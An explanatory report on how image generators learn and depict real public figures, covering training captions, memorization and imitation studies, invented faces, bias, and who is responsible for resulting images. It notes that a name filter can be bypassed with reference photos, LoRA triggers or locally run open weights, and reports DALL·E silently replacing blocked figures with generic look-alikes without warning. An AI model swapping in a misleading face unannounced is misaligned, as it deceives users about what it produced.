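# How image generators depict real public figures, and who is responsible for the images

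## What it means for an image generator to depict a real person

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. OpenAI and Google build theirs into their chat assistants, ChatGPT and Gemini. Alibaba publishes Z-Image as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that determine what it does) and run or modify it on their own computer.

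Many image generators can depict a specific living person. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company's new generator could often depict a public figure "based solely on a text prompt". A system card is a developer's published account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards, and a public figure is a person widely known or active in public affairs. The user needs no photograph or retouching skills. The legal and other consequences depend a good deal on how the person's face got into the image and who put it there.

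### From captioned pictures to new ones

Developers train image generators on enormous collections of captioned pictures. In *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one such collection at Alibaba in unusual detail. They began with billions of picture-and-text pairs from public datasets such as LAION-5B, from websites, search engines and shopping platforms, and cut these down to 440 million pictures.

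They also deliberately collected pictures of named subjects. They took more than 100 million entries from Wikidata, a public database that covers people, places and things, ranked them by prominence, had an AI model estimate how widely the public recognizes each one, and kept about 3 million. They then fetched pictures from the web for each name and discarded those that did not show the right subject, which left about 27 million pairs of picture and name. OpenAI discloses much less. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists public internet data, data from partners, and material from users and trainers, and mentions filters that reduce personal information, but gives no quantities.

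An image generator can only connect a name with a face if the two appear together in its training data, so the captions matter as much as the pictures. Early collections used whatever text accompanied a picture online. Developers now routinely have AI models write new, much more detailed captions, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026). These captions might well leave out names, describing a head of government as "a woman in a grey suit at a lectern", so developers add the names back. Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes a separate program that identifies characters, landmarks, brands and artworks and passes their names to the captioning model. The captions in *Z-Image* (2025) also name public figures. The link between a name and a face in a current model therefore depends partly on what happened to be on the web and partly on developers'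 design decisions.

Two methods of turning captions into pictures dominate, as *LACON* (2026) notes in its review of the field: diffusion and autoregression.

Diffusion works by removing noise. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, compares the underlying idea to a sugar cube that dissolves in tea, with the model learning to run the process backwards. During training, software takes a picture and mixes it with random speckle:

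noisy picture = √a × original picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The number *a* lies between 0 and 1. The picture is almost intact when *a* is near 1 and almost entirely noise when *a* is near 0. The model receives the noisy picture and its caption, then outputs an estimate of the noise. The software measures the average squared difference between that estimate and the noise it added, adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the difference, and moves on to the next picture.

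The model learns faces without explicit instructions to do so. When noise hides most of a portrait during training, a name in the caption helps the model estimate the image more accurately, so the training adjustments gradually link the name to the person's features.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Early diffusion models needed around a thousand steps, while the fast version of Z-Image needs eight. The prompt steers every step. In a common technique called classifier-free guidance, the model estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the program combines the results:

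estimate used = (1 + w) × estimate with prompt − w × estimate without prompt

With *w* set to 3, the program multiplies the first estimate by four and subtracts three times the second. This exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes. If the prompt contains a politician's name, the picture moves towards the features that the name makes more likely. Different starting noise gives a different picture of the same politician.

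An autoregressive model builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence word by word. An encoder first converts each training picture into a grid of codes. In Parti, one of the systems Shirvani describes, the grid is 32 by 32, so a picture becomes a sequence of 1,024 codes. The model learns to predict each code from the caption and the codes before it, and a decoder turns the finished grid into pixels. OpenAI's 2025 card describes its earlier DALL·E models as diffusion models and the generator inside GPT-4o as autoregressive.

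The choice of method makes little difference to the person depicted. With either method, the program computes a new image from its parameters rather than retrieving a stored photograph.

### Likeness, and why it is not a copy

In this report, a likeness is any depiction from which viewers can recognize a particular real person. This includes a pencil caricature that people recognize at once, but not a realistic portrait whose subject they can't identify.

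Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, reached a similar view by reading court cases. In one, a man sued the rapper Cardi B because her album cover showed his back tattoos on a model whose face was out of sight. The court treated whether he was identifiable as a question for a jury. In another, Israel's Supreme Court considered a coffee commercial with an actor who resembled George Clooney, and held that a reasonable viewer would see no likeness because the aim was to ridicule, not to imitate. Bariach and colleagues conclude that no objective trait determines whether a picture depicts someone. Their definition is narrower than the one above because it also requires that viewers be likely to wonder whether the picture represents the person.

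Officials often use an even narrower term. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 1 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2024) concerns "digital replicas", meaning videos, images or recordings that "realistically but falsely depict an individual". This excludes obvious cartoons, which are likenesses but aren't realistic.

A likeness is also different from a copy of a photograph. A model sometimes reproduces a specific training photograph nearly unchanged, which is called memorization. Far more often it produces a new picture, with a pose, setting and lighting that no camera ever recorded, in which a person from the training data is recognizable. That is imitation. (Bariach and colleagues use "memorise" more loosely, for a model's ability to recreate a person's appearance at all.)

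Copyright protects a photograph of a person but not the person's face. The copyright in a portrait normally belongs to the photographer or the photographer's employer, so the person who posed rarely has a copyright to enforce. If a generated picture shows the same face but copies nothing from a particular photograph, the photographer may have no claim either. People who object to a generated picture of themselves therefore mostly have to rely on other laws. The U.S. Copyright Office found gaps in the existing protections and recommended that Congress pass a separate law against knowingly distributing unauthorized digital replicas.

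### Three routes to a real face

The simplest way to depict a real person with an image generator is to type their name. This works if the model can produce the right face from the name, which depends on the training data, and above all on how many pictures of the person were in it. Bariach and colleagues call a model "indexically sufficient" for a person when it can produce that person's likeness from prior knowledge. Models are usually indexically sufficient for presidents and film stars, but not for most people.

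The second route is a reference photo. The user uploads a picture of someone and asks for a new one, and that person need not appear in the model's training data. This method is more flexible than it was in 2024, when Bariach and colleagues wrote that it could typically change the surroundings or clothes in a photograph but not place the person freely in new scenes. According to Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, the developer guide to the generators in Gemini, one request can include up to 14 reference images. Four or five of these, depending on the model, can show people or other characters whose appearance should stay consistent. One sample prompt asks for an office group photo of "these people" making funny faces.

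Uploading a reference photo is becoming optional. The heise online article *Google Photos & Nano Banana 2* reports that Google's generator can, with permission, use a user's own photo library to make pictures of people close to them. Google's guide also describes a mode in which the model fetches images from the web as visual context. The guide's examples are a bird and a butterfly, so the mode may not work for people. If it does, it would be harder to distinguish a face the model learned in training from a face someone supplied.

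The third route is an add-on trained on one person, usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves the original model's parameters unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. If a layer of the model is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, it holds nearly 17 million in all. A LoRA can adjust the whole table by multiplying two smaller tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and adding the result to the original. The smaller tables hold about 131,000 numbers together, less than one percent as many, so training is quick and the file is easy to share.

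*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that a person can make a model variant that depicts a specific individual with as few as 20 pictures, 15 minutes and a well-equipped home computer. The researchers counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants made to depict identifiable people, nearly all of them on Civitai, a website for sharing such files. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and in a closer analysis of 2,000 variants, 96% targeted women. The researchers generated no pictures themselves, for ethical reasons, and nobody knows how many pictures other people have made with the files.

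A name filter, which refuses or alters a request because it names a listed person, addresses only the first of these routes. With a reference photo, the user can write "show this man in handcuffs between two police officers", which contains no name to catch. An add-on responds to a trigger, a label that its maker chooses and that could be a nonsense word. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) describes LoRAs trained on 19 public figures, with 19 to 46 web photographs of each. It also describes matched pairs with the same pictures and the same captions apart from the trigger. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can also leave the filter out.

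The filter sometimes fails even on the first route. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that an early version of the model sometimes drew public figures whom the prompt had not named. OpenAI's 2026 system card describes checks on the prompt, any uploaded picture, the two in combination, and the finished image. The combination is checked because an ordinary holiday photo and an ordinary-sounding instruction can together suggest something that neither would alone.

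### Who has a hand in the picture

Between the first training photograph and the picture on somebody's phone stand up to six parties. In order, they are:

| Party | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset compiler | Gathers the pictures and captions | The makers of LAION-5B; Alibaba's data team |
| Developer | Trains the model, or an add-on to it | OpenAI; a hobbyist who trains a LoRA |
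| Operator | Runs the service through which people use the model | OpenAI, for ChatGPT |
| User | Types the request and supplies any reference photos | Anyone with an account |
| Publisher | Makes the picture public | A newspaper, an advertiser, a person who posts it |
| Hosting platform | Stores and shows what others upload | A social network; Civitai, for add-ons |

One party may have several of these roles. OpenAI is both developer and operator of ChatGPT's image generator. Someone who downloads Z-Image, makes a picture on a laptop and posts it is the operator, user and publisher, and no company handles the request.

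Bariach and colleagues divide a similar list into those who help generate a likeness and those who help distribute it. They argue that most harms arise only with distribution, because the person who made the picture knows it is false, so a fake news photo that stays on its maker's computer misleads nobody. They make exceptions, chiefly for sexual images, where they argue that making the image is itself part of the harm. Whether one accepts that exception affects which of the six parties could have prevented the harm, since a social network can act only on images that reach it.

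### Five test cases

The same five pictures will serve to test each rule and safeguard. All of them are imagined, and so are the people in them.

- The arrest picture is a photorealistic image of a named, serving prime minister being led away by police. No arrest has taken place. A user posts the picture as news.
- The cartoon shows the same prime minister as a giant baby. It is plainly a drawing, and everyone who follows politics can tell who it is.
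- The advertisement shows a well-known basketball star with a product. The star never agreed to appear in it.
- The wrong face begins with a request for a portrait of a little-known local councillor. The model has no face to go with the name and invents a plausible one, which a website publishes as the councillor's portrait.
- The sexualized picture shows an adult singer, recognizably, in a sexual pose. She did not consent to it.

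In 2023, people circulated generated images like the arrest picture, of Donald Trump and of the Dalai Lama under arrest. The arrest picture and the cartoon show the same person and could come from the same model through the same name, so a filter that checks only names has to treat them alike. Any of the three routes could produce the advertisement or the sexualized picture.

The wrong face is a fabrication and comes about in none of these ways. The model has not learned a face for the councillor's name, so it generates one. By the definition above, the result is not a likeness of the councillor, since nobody who knows the councillor would recognize it, though it may happen to resemble a stranger. But the caption attaches it to a real person, and readers who have never met the councillor cannot tell that the face is wrong.

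## How a model learns the face that goes with a name

An image generator may draw the prime minister correctly but invent a face for a local councillor, mostly because its training data contained many captioned pictures of the prime minister and few or none of the councillor. Researchers have tried to measure both memorization and imitation. Lawyers often cite the better-known work on memorization, but the work on imitation is more useful for explaining this difference.

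### Searching for copied photographs

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tried to recover training photographs from Stable Diffusion, an early open-weight model. A model almost never gets every pixel right, so they needed a rule for what counts as a copy. They used a distance between pictures:

distance = √(sum of squared differences between matching pixel values ÷ number of pixel values)

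The result ranges from 0, for identical pictures, to 1. A training picture counted as extracted if someone could get the model to produce a version within 0.15 of it without feeding in the original. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. The paper's best-known example is a portrait of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz. With her name as the prompt, Stable Diffusion produced a picture 0.031 away from the original.

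The researchers expected to find copies mainly among pictures that occur many times in the training data. They therefore took the 350,000 most-duplicated of the model's 160 million training pictures, used their captions as prompts, and generated 500 pictures from each caption, or 175 million in total. Different starting noise should produce different pictures, so if at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, the software flagged a probable copy, which the researchers compared with the training data.

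The researchers found 94 pictures within the 0.15 limit and 13 more that looked like near-copies to the eye. (The paper gives a total of 109, although these add up to 107.) Of the extracted pictures, 58% were photographs with a recognizable person as the main subject.

Most of the extracted pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. That probably overstates how many copies a model needs to memorize a picture, because the researchers searched only among duplicated pictures. Duplication clearly helps, but a model can memorize a picture without it. The researchers also tested Imagen, a larger Google model that was not public, and extracted 3 of the 500 most unusual pictures in its training data, each of which occurred there only once. The same approach extracted nothing from Stable Diffusion, even with 10,000 unusual pictures.

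Removing duplicates from the training data reduces copying only modestly. Nasr and colleagues trained a small model on 50,000 tiny pictures, then removed 5,275 near-duplicates and retrained it. The number of training pictures it reproduced fell from 1,280 to 986, a drop of less than a quarter. The researchers expected a larger effect in big models.

*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that follow-up research found captions about as important as duplication. Copying was common in models that take text prompts and much rarer in models that don't. Removing duplicates eliminates repeated copies of one photograph but leaves a hundred different photographs of the same politician, so it should do little to prevent imitation.

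### The Obama picture and the courts

Nasr and colleagues also asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama. The result was entirely recognizable, but they did not count it as memorized, because even the four closest training pictures were more than 0.3 away, twice the limit. They acknowledged that such a picture could still harm someone's privacy.

The definition gives this result because it compares pixels and ignores who is pictured. If a man turns his head slightly, thousands of pixels change, even though he is the same man. Unrelated pictures can also have similar pixels. In the experiments with tiny pictures, unrelated blue skies came within 0.05 of each other.

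This makes the paper a poor guide to whether a model can depict someone. It is not a simple guide to copyright either, as Nicholas Carlini, one of its co-authors, explains in an essay for lawyers, *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025). One court filing compared the 109 copies with the 175 million generated pictures, which makes copying look like a one-in-1.6-million event. Carlini calls 175 million the wrong denominator because it counts 500 attempts to reproduce each of 350,000 pictures. Dividing by 350,000 instead gives a rate of about one in 3,200.

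Even that figure doesn't measure how often models copy in ordinary use. The researchers chose prompts likely to expose copies, which raises the figure, but their strict definition of a copy also leaves many out. They wanted a minimum that no one could dispute. Carlini thinks the only safe conclusion is that models sometimes reproduce training pictures.

Lawyers on the other side have overreached too. One filing quoted the paper's remark that diffusion models are "explicitly trained to reconstruct the training set". Carlini replies that this describes the calculation used in training, not what anyone wants the finished model to do. The photo agency Getty Images also cited the paper, though the researchers had found no Getty pictures among the copies. Carlini advises collecting evidence about the specific model in dispute. A court took a similar view in a case about GitHub's programming assistant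 Copilot. It gave little weight to a related study of text models, partly because the study did not concern the plaintiffs' own works.

### Counting pictures of a person

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, measured imitation directly. They wanted to know how many training pictures of a person a model needs before it can produce a recognizable picture of them. They call this number the imitation threshold:

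threshold for person *j* = min { *k* : I<sub>j</sub>(M<sub>k</sub>(p<sub>j</sub>)) = 1 }

The threshold is the smallest number of pictures of a person that a model's training data must contain for the person to be recognizable in images generated from prompts with their name.

The direct way to find how many pictures a model needs to learn a face would be to train one model with 100 pictures of a person, another with 200, and so on. The researchers estimated that this would cost about $10 million for one person with 100,000 pictures, even with an efficient search. Instead, they compared different people within the same finished model. If the model depicts people with 150 training pictures incorrectly and people with 500 correctly, the threshold should lie between those numbers.

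The researchers assembled four sets of 400 people: celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. For the artists, they tested painting style rather than faces. They used three versions of Stable Diffusion and a related model, LDM, because the training data for all four were public.

To count someone's pictures, they first searched the captions for the name. They then checked the faces against up to ten reference photographs, using face embeddings. A face embedding is a list of numbers computed from a face, so that pictures of the same person get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine:

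similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. Average similarity among the reference photographs was at least 0.56 for pictures of the same person and at most 0.36 for pictures of different people. The researchers set the cutoff halfway between, at 0.46.

The face check matters because captions are unreliable. Pictures captioned with the name of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother, do not always show her. On average, the person or style in the caption was present in only about 60% of the pictures. So if 400 captions name a politician, there may be only about 240 usable pictures:

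400 × 0.60 = 240

For politicians, the estimated threshold in Stable Diffusion 1.1 is 284 usable pictures. Counting only captions would put this politician well above the threshold, even though there are too few usable pictures to reach it. If the same 60% of captions came with usable pictures, it would take about 473 captions to reach 284.

The models probably trained on more pictures of each person than the study counted, because many web links in the datasets no longer worked and the researchers could download only 74% of the candidate pictures.

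The researchers also left out pictures whose captions don't name the person. To check whether this mattered, they looked for ten celebrities in 100,000 random training pictures. Abraham Lincoln's face turned up 52 times, only once with his name in the caption. The researchers describe the 51 missed pictures as 0.051% of the sample, but they are 98% of the Lincoln pictures. Across all ten celebrities, the caption included the name in 6 of 120 matches. Some matches may be mistakes, and a picture without a name probably does little to connect the name with the face. Still, the threshold counts only pictures whose captions name the person, and the total number of pictures of that person could be much higher.

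### From scores to a threshold

The researchers generated 1,000 pictures of each person, 200 from each of five prompts such as "Close-up headshot of X". They chose prompts unlike the training captions so that the model would be less likely to reproduce a training photograph. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that only one of the five prompts appeared in the main dataset's 2.3 billion captions, and that it appeared three times.

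The imitation score is the average similarity between the generated faces and the ten training pictures they resemble most. Comparing them with every training picture would penalize a model for learning only one version of a person's appearance. Training pictures of Samuel L. Jackson show him at different ages, with various hairstyles and beards. Stable Diffusion's images of him are plainly recognizable, but they consistently show him middle-aged and bald, with little or no beard.

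The researchers then sorted the 400 people from fewest pictures to most and used a change-detection algorithm, which finds the points in a sequence where the average shifts. They took the first shift as the threshold. Scores were near 0 for people with few pictures and reached about 0.5 for those with the most.

The thresholds across all sets and models ranged from about 200 to 700 pictures, in round numbers. For faces alone, they were:

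| Model | Training data | Celebrities | Politicians |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LDM | LAION-400M | 626 | 449 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | LAION2B-en | 399 | 284 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION2B-en | 371 | 302 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B | 617 | 385 |

These numbers are less exact than they look. The paper's results table gives margins of 5 pictures or fewer, but the text gives 399 ± 85 for celebrities and 284 ± 87 for politicians in Stable Diffusion 1.1. This is probably because the researchers repeated the calculation on 1,000 random subsets of people, so that the small margins describe the uncertainty of the average over all runs and the large ones describe how much the runs differed. The large margins are more useful here because they show how much the threshold depends on who is on the list.

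Every model needed fewer pictures to learn a politician's face than a celebrity's. Verma and colleagues suggest that this is because politicians more often appear alone. When a picture has only one face, it's obvious which face the name belongs to. Among people with fewer than 1,000 pictures, politicians had about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities.

The scores agree fairly well with human judgment. Fifteen participants rated how closely pictures of 40 celebrities, half from each side of the threshold, resembled the real person. The threshold correctly predicted whether participants would find the likeness successful for 33 of the 40 celebrities (82.5%).

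### Three assumptions

Comparing different people in one model works only under certain assumptions. Verma and colleagues tested three of these assumptions and concluded that all three hold. Their tests support the general pattern, but less strongly than that conclusion suggests.

One assumption is that people are comparable, so two politicians with 300 pictures each should get similar scores. To test this, the researchers compared pairs of people whose counts differed by fewer than 10 pictures. The average difference in score was 0.0007 for celebrities and 0.0023 for politicians. But positive and negative differences cancel out in an average, and the paper's plot shows individual differences spread widely on both sides of zero. The test therefore shows that errors balance out across a group, but it doesn't show that any two people are comparable.

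Another assumption is that nothing besides the number of pictures drives the score. For this, the researchers actually changed the number. They took Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ten politicians who had become prominent too late for its training data, including Javier Milei, now Argentina's president. They trained the model further on mixtures of 10,000 pictures, of which between 50 and 800 showed the politician in question. The average scores at some of these numbers were:

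| Pictures of the politician | 50 | 100 | 200 | 250 | 400 | 600 | 800 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average score | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

In the original model, politicians above the threshold had an average score of 0.26. The new politicians reached this score at 250 pictures, close to the 234 that the researchers had estimated for Stable Diffusion 1.4 without retraining. This result is the study's best evidence that adding pictures improves the likeness.

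The experiment only partly replicates the original training, because the model could already draw faces and because 250 pictures in 10,000 is one in 40, while 250 in the original dataset would be about one in nine million. The average likeness also doesn't jump suddenly at 250 pictures. Each person's likeness may improve gradually, or each may improve suddenly but at a different number of pictures, which the average would hide. Either way, people do not all become recognizable at the same number.

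The remaining assumption is that every picture counts equally. The researchers randomly selected 400 pictures of a politician, retrained the model, and repeated this 20 times for each of five politicians. The scores barely changed, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03. But random batches of 400 will usually contain a similar mix of good and bad pictures, so this is weak evidence about individual pictures. The researchers' explanation for the gap between celebrities and politicians implies that a solo portrait counts more than a group photo.

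The same experiment also casts doubt on whether people are comparable. With 400 pictures each, the five politicians' average scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.38, a gap much larger than the variation between batches.

### Why it cannot settle one person's case

Verma and colleagues state that their method estimates a threshold for a group, such as politicians or art styles, not for any one member. They still suggest using it as evidence in copyright and privacy disputes, and write that a model cannot reproduce a person or style with fewer pictures than the threshold. The exceptions they report show that this claim is too strong.

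The actress Thandiwe Newton had only 172 pictures in the data, well below the threshold, but scored 0.26, while celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. Another 12,177 pictures had captions that used an older spelling of her name, Thandie. Spelling may also explain why Cristiano Ronaldo, one of the most photographed athletes in the world, has a count of just 980 in the study, which lists him as "Christiano".

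A person with many pictures can also have a low score. Cacee Cobb, an American television personality, had 706 pictures but a low score, and she was alone in only six of them. Group photos explained only about a fifth of such cases, and the researchers found no common cause for the rest.

High office doesn't guarantee many pictures either. In the English-language dataset, Barack Obama had 261,220 pictures and Angela Merkel had 71,759. Kaja Kallas, then prime minister of Estonia, had 104, and Gabriel Boric, who became president of Chile in 2022, had 9. Some of these counts may be too low for the same reason as Newton's, but they suggest that the arrest picture could fail for a serving prime minister if the user typed only a name, though the user could still upload a photograph.

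The threshold also applies only to a model's original training. Someone who makes an add-on can train on the same few pictures repeatedly, so 20 can be enough for a LoRA, even though the models in this study needed hundreds.

People can test whether a particular model can depict them by entering their name several times and looking at the results. Counting their pictures in the training data can help explain the outcome but is a poor substitute for the test. If a service refuses the name, the test shows only that the safeguard works, and the underlying model may still be able to produce the face.

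### Newer and closed models

All four models in the study date from 2022 or earlier, and Verma and colleagues say they cannot tell whether their numbers apply to larger models or larger datasets. Outsiders can't repeat the study on the generators in ChatGPT or Gemini because they don't have the training pictures and captions. The developers could repeat it, but OpenAI's 2026 system card doesn't say how many training pictures there are in total or how many show any particular person.

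The number of pictures needed to learn a face probably varies between models. A larger model might need fewer, and captions that reliably name the right person, as Tencent and Alibaba intend theirs to do, should also reduce the number. If a developer's captions leave names out, a model might not connect a name to a face even after training on thousands of photographs.

Alibaba's collection of named subjects has about 27 million pictures of 3 million subjects, an average of nine each. That is far below any threshold in the table, but the collection supplements the company's general web pictures, and nobody has published a count for the two together.

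Research in 2026 has filled only part of this gap. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) still treats memorization as the reproduction of exact or nearly exact training pictures, and tries to prevent it during generation. The method is for people who build on a finished model and cannot change its original training. Because it addresses copied pictures, a model could pass its test and still produce a new picture that closely resembles a prime minister.

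*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), a study of open-weight models, found that the newer Flux models reproduced celebrities less faithfully than the older SDXL. Users have speculated that Flux's developer rewrote the training captions or removed names from them, but they cannot check without the training data.

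## How likenesses go wrong: invented, generic and altered faces

A fabrication such as the councillor's portrait differs from a poor imitation, in which the model has learned some of the person's real features but renders them badly.

In 2024, people shared generated pictures of Kamala Harris as a "communist dictator" that looked little like her, even though she was vice president and a huge number of photographs of her existed. Futurism's *Imitation Kamala* speculates that face recognition software may have struggled to identify her in large datasets because it works less well on darker skin. Generators learn names mainly from captions, so this weakness would matter only if a developer used such software to prepare the data.

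One picture rarely shows whether the model invented a face or imitated the real one poorly. It helps to compare pictures made with the real name to pictures made with a similar invented name. If the real name produces a closer likeness, the model has learned something about the person's face.

Image generators return a picture for every prompt, even one with words they never learned, according to *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025). The Tagalog word "pagpag", for a dish made from scavenged leftovers, can produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face. Among more than 750,000 pictures from the generator Midjourney, the researchers found nearly identical images that recurred across unrelated prompts. But familiar words outweigh unfamiliar ones. A request for a councillor's portrait contains "councillor", "portrait"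 and probably a common first name, so the likely result is a conventional-looking politician.

### Detecting an invented face without a photograph

Alper and colleagues wanted to detect fabrication without a photograph of the person or access to the training data. Their NAMESAKES dataset covers 1,269 people with English Wikipedia entries, from global stars to people whose pages had about ten views on the day of the count. Each real name has an altered partner, made by replacing every part with the closest different name that starts with the same letter. Jodie Foster becomes Jolie Fuster. The researchers generated four pictures per name with each of four models, two versions of SDXL and two of Flux. (They call imitation "identity memorization", but they do not mean the copying of training photographs.)

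Reference similarity measures how closely the generated faces resemble the real person:

s<sub>gt</sub> = (1/k) × Σ e<sub>i</sub> · e<sub>gt</sub>

Here *k* is the number of generated pictures, e<sub>i</sub> is the face embedding of picture *i*, and e<sub>gt</sub> is the embedding of one real photograph. All embeddings have length 1, so each product is the cosine similarity. For the actress Casey Wilson, the SDXL models scored above 0.37 and the Flux models below 0.07.

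More famous people generally got better likenesses. The correlation between page views and reference similarity ranged from 0.36 to 0.53, depending on the model, so page views account for only about 13% to 28% of the variation in similarity. Single-day views of a person's English Wikipedia page are a rough measure of fame, and an even rougher measure of how many captioned photographs of that person a model trained on.

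The researchers then looked for signs of fabrication in the generated pictures alone. Dispersion measures how much the faces for one name differ from each other:

δ = (1/k) × Σ |e<sub>i</sub> − ē|²

The symbol ē stands for the average of the embeddings. Suppose that four faces all have the same similarity *c* to each other. Because every embedding has length 1, dispersion equals 1 − |ē|², and |ē|² is the average of all 16 products between the four embeddings. Four of these compare a face with itself and equal 1, while the other 12 equal *c*:

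δ = 1 − (4 + 12c) ÷ 16 = 3(1 − c) ÷ 4

Dispersion is 0.15 when the faces are very similar (*c* = 0.8) and 0.60 when they have little in common (*c* = 0.2). Altered names averaged a dispersion of 0.58 on SDXL-Base, which corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.23, so the four pictures for an unknown name tend to look like four different people.

This measure has a weakness: four pictures can agree on the wrong face. Flux and the faster version of SDXL produce less varied pictures in general, and dispersion predicts resemblance less well for them. The researchers therefore added centroid similarity, which compares the average face for one name with the average faces for all the others and takes the closest match:

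s<sub>cen</sub> = max (ê · ê′)

Here ê is the average embedding for the name, rescaled to length 1, and ê′ is the same for another name. A high value means some other name produces almost the same face, which is probably generic.

The table shows how well the two measures work together. AUC is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen real name above a randomly chosen altered one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

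| Model | Variation in reference similarity explained | AUC, all names | AUC, more famous half | AUC, less famous half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SDXL-Base | 58% | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 44% | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Flux1-Dev | 35% | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 33% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

AUC here measures how well the test separates real names from altered ones. Many of the real names belong to people whose faces the models never learned, so a perfect score would be suspicious. For the least famous tenth of the real names, AUC was between 0.41 and 0.56, close to chance, as expected if the models learned no face for either name.

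The test is useful for surveying a model but not for deciding one person's case. It does not handle shared names (Michael Jordan is both a basketball player and a machine-learning researcher), changes of name, or people who now look very different. The dataset is also skewed, with 938 White people and 757 men among its 1,269 people.

Face recognition software also seems to be biased, measuring likeness less accurately for some groups than for others. Alper and colleagues asked people to rate how closely SDXL-Base's pictures of 100 celebrities matched real photographs. The ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with the software's scores for White celebrities, but 0.44 for Black and 0.36 for Asian celebrities. The correlation was also lower for women (0.47) than for men (0.65). These numbers are imprecise because each group was small.

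### What a name suggests

A fabricated face still reflects the name. Alper and colleagues blended several generated faces for unfamiliar names such as Gertrude Schwartz and Mehmet Demir, and each blend showed the gender, race and age that the model associated with the name. *Limitations of Face Image Generation* (2023) had already found that generators treat names as indicators of ethnicity and sex. It also found that each name produced a consistent identity across different starting noise, but the high dispersion in NAMESAKES contradicts this, at least for unknown names on SDXL-Base. A user who repeatedly asks for the councillor may therefore get one wrong face or several, depending on the model.

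When neither the name nor the prompt indicates what a person looks like, models produce common types of faces. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), every model tested produced too many faces under 40 when the prompt specified no demographics, and most produced too many that looked White. Tencent's Hunyuan was an exception, with about 90% Asian faces. Later training can also narrow the range of faces. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that tuning models with PickScore, a program that predicts which pictures people will prefer, tended to make faces younger and more feminine, and often turned non-White faces White.

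Before the 2024 European election, the German research group AlgorithmWatch prompted Midjourney, Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3 with the names of real German candidates. The prompts, in English and German, were harmless and gender-neutral, such as "X gives a speech to a crowd". In *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, Kayser-Bril reports that the 8,700 resulting pictures rarely looked as if they might show the actual candidate.

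The generators consistently depicted the female politicians as young, white and thin, and often showed the men in their fifties, with a large chin and a beard. Based on names alone, they added Turkish, Armenian and Thai flags and put some women in headscarves. Some names produced images of angry people who seemed close to violence, which Kayser-Bril considers possible evidence of anti-Muslim bias. A Russian-sounding name produced an image of Lenin, and the surname of Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, sometimes produced images of geese.

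AlgorithmWatch chose not to count these patterns, because judging age, gender and race is difficult and using software to do it would have added errors. So the audit shows that such pictures occur in ordinary use, but not how often. The models it tested are also more than two years old.

### When the service removes the name

An image model may produce the wrong face because it never received the person's name, even if it could have depicted them correctly. DALL·E 3 automatically rewrote users' prompts before passing them to the image model. When AlgorithmWatch asked in German for an image of Hannah Neumann giving a speech, the rewritten prompt described "a blonde female politician" and left out her name. For "Alexandra Geese is having dinner with staff", which does not mention politics, the rewritten prompt described an influential European female politician. Some part of the system had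 evidently connected Geese's name with her job, but the image model received only a description that would fit many other women.

The GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage worldwide, saw the same method applied to much more famous people. Its *Generative Image AI* reports that when someone requested a blocked public figure, DALL·E often returned a person with supposedly similar characteristics, without refusing or giving a warning. It replaced Joe Biden with a tired older man, and Barack and Michelle Obama with white people.

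When asked which traits it associated with Barack Obama, the chatbot listed short hair, a hint of gray and a dignified expression, but not his race. The image model may have received a description that omitted race and drawn a white politician by default. But the chatbot gave this list after it had made the picture, so the list may not match the prompt that the image model received. The post also reports only a handful of examples, not a systematic test, and the system's behavior changed from one day to the next.

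Substituting a generic face protects the Obamas from a realistic fake only if viewers know what the Obamas look like. The GDELT Project worries that people who don't know a foreign leader's face could mistake the generic face for the real one. If a service did this with the arrest picture, voters at home would notice that the man in handcuffs was not their prime minister, but readers abroad might not.

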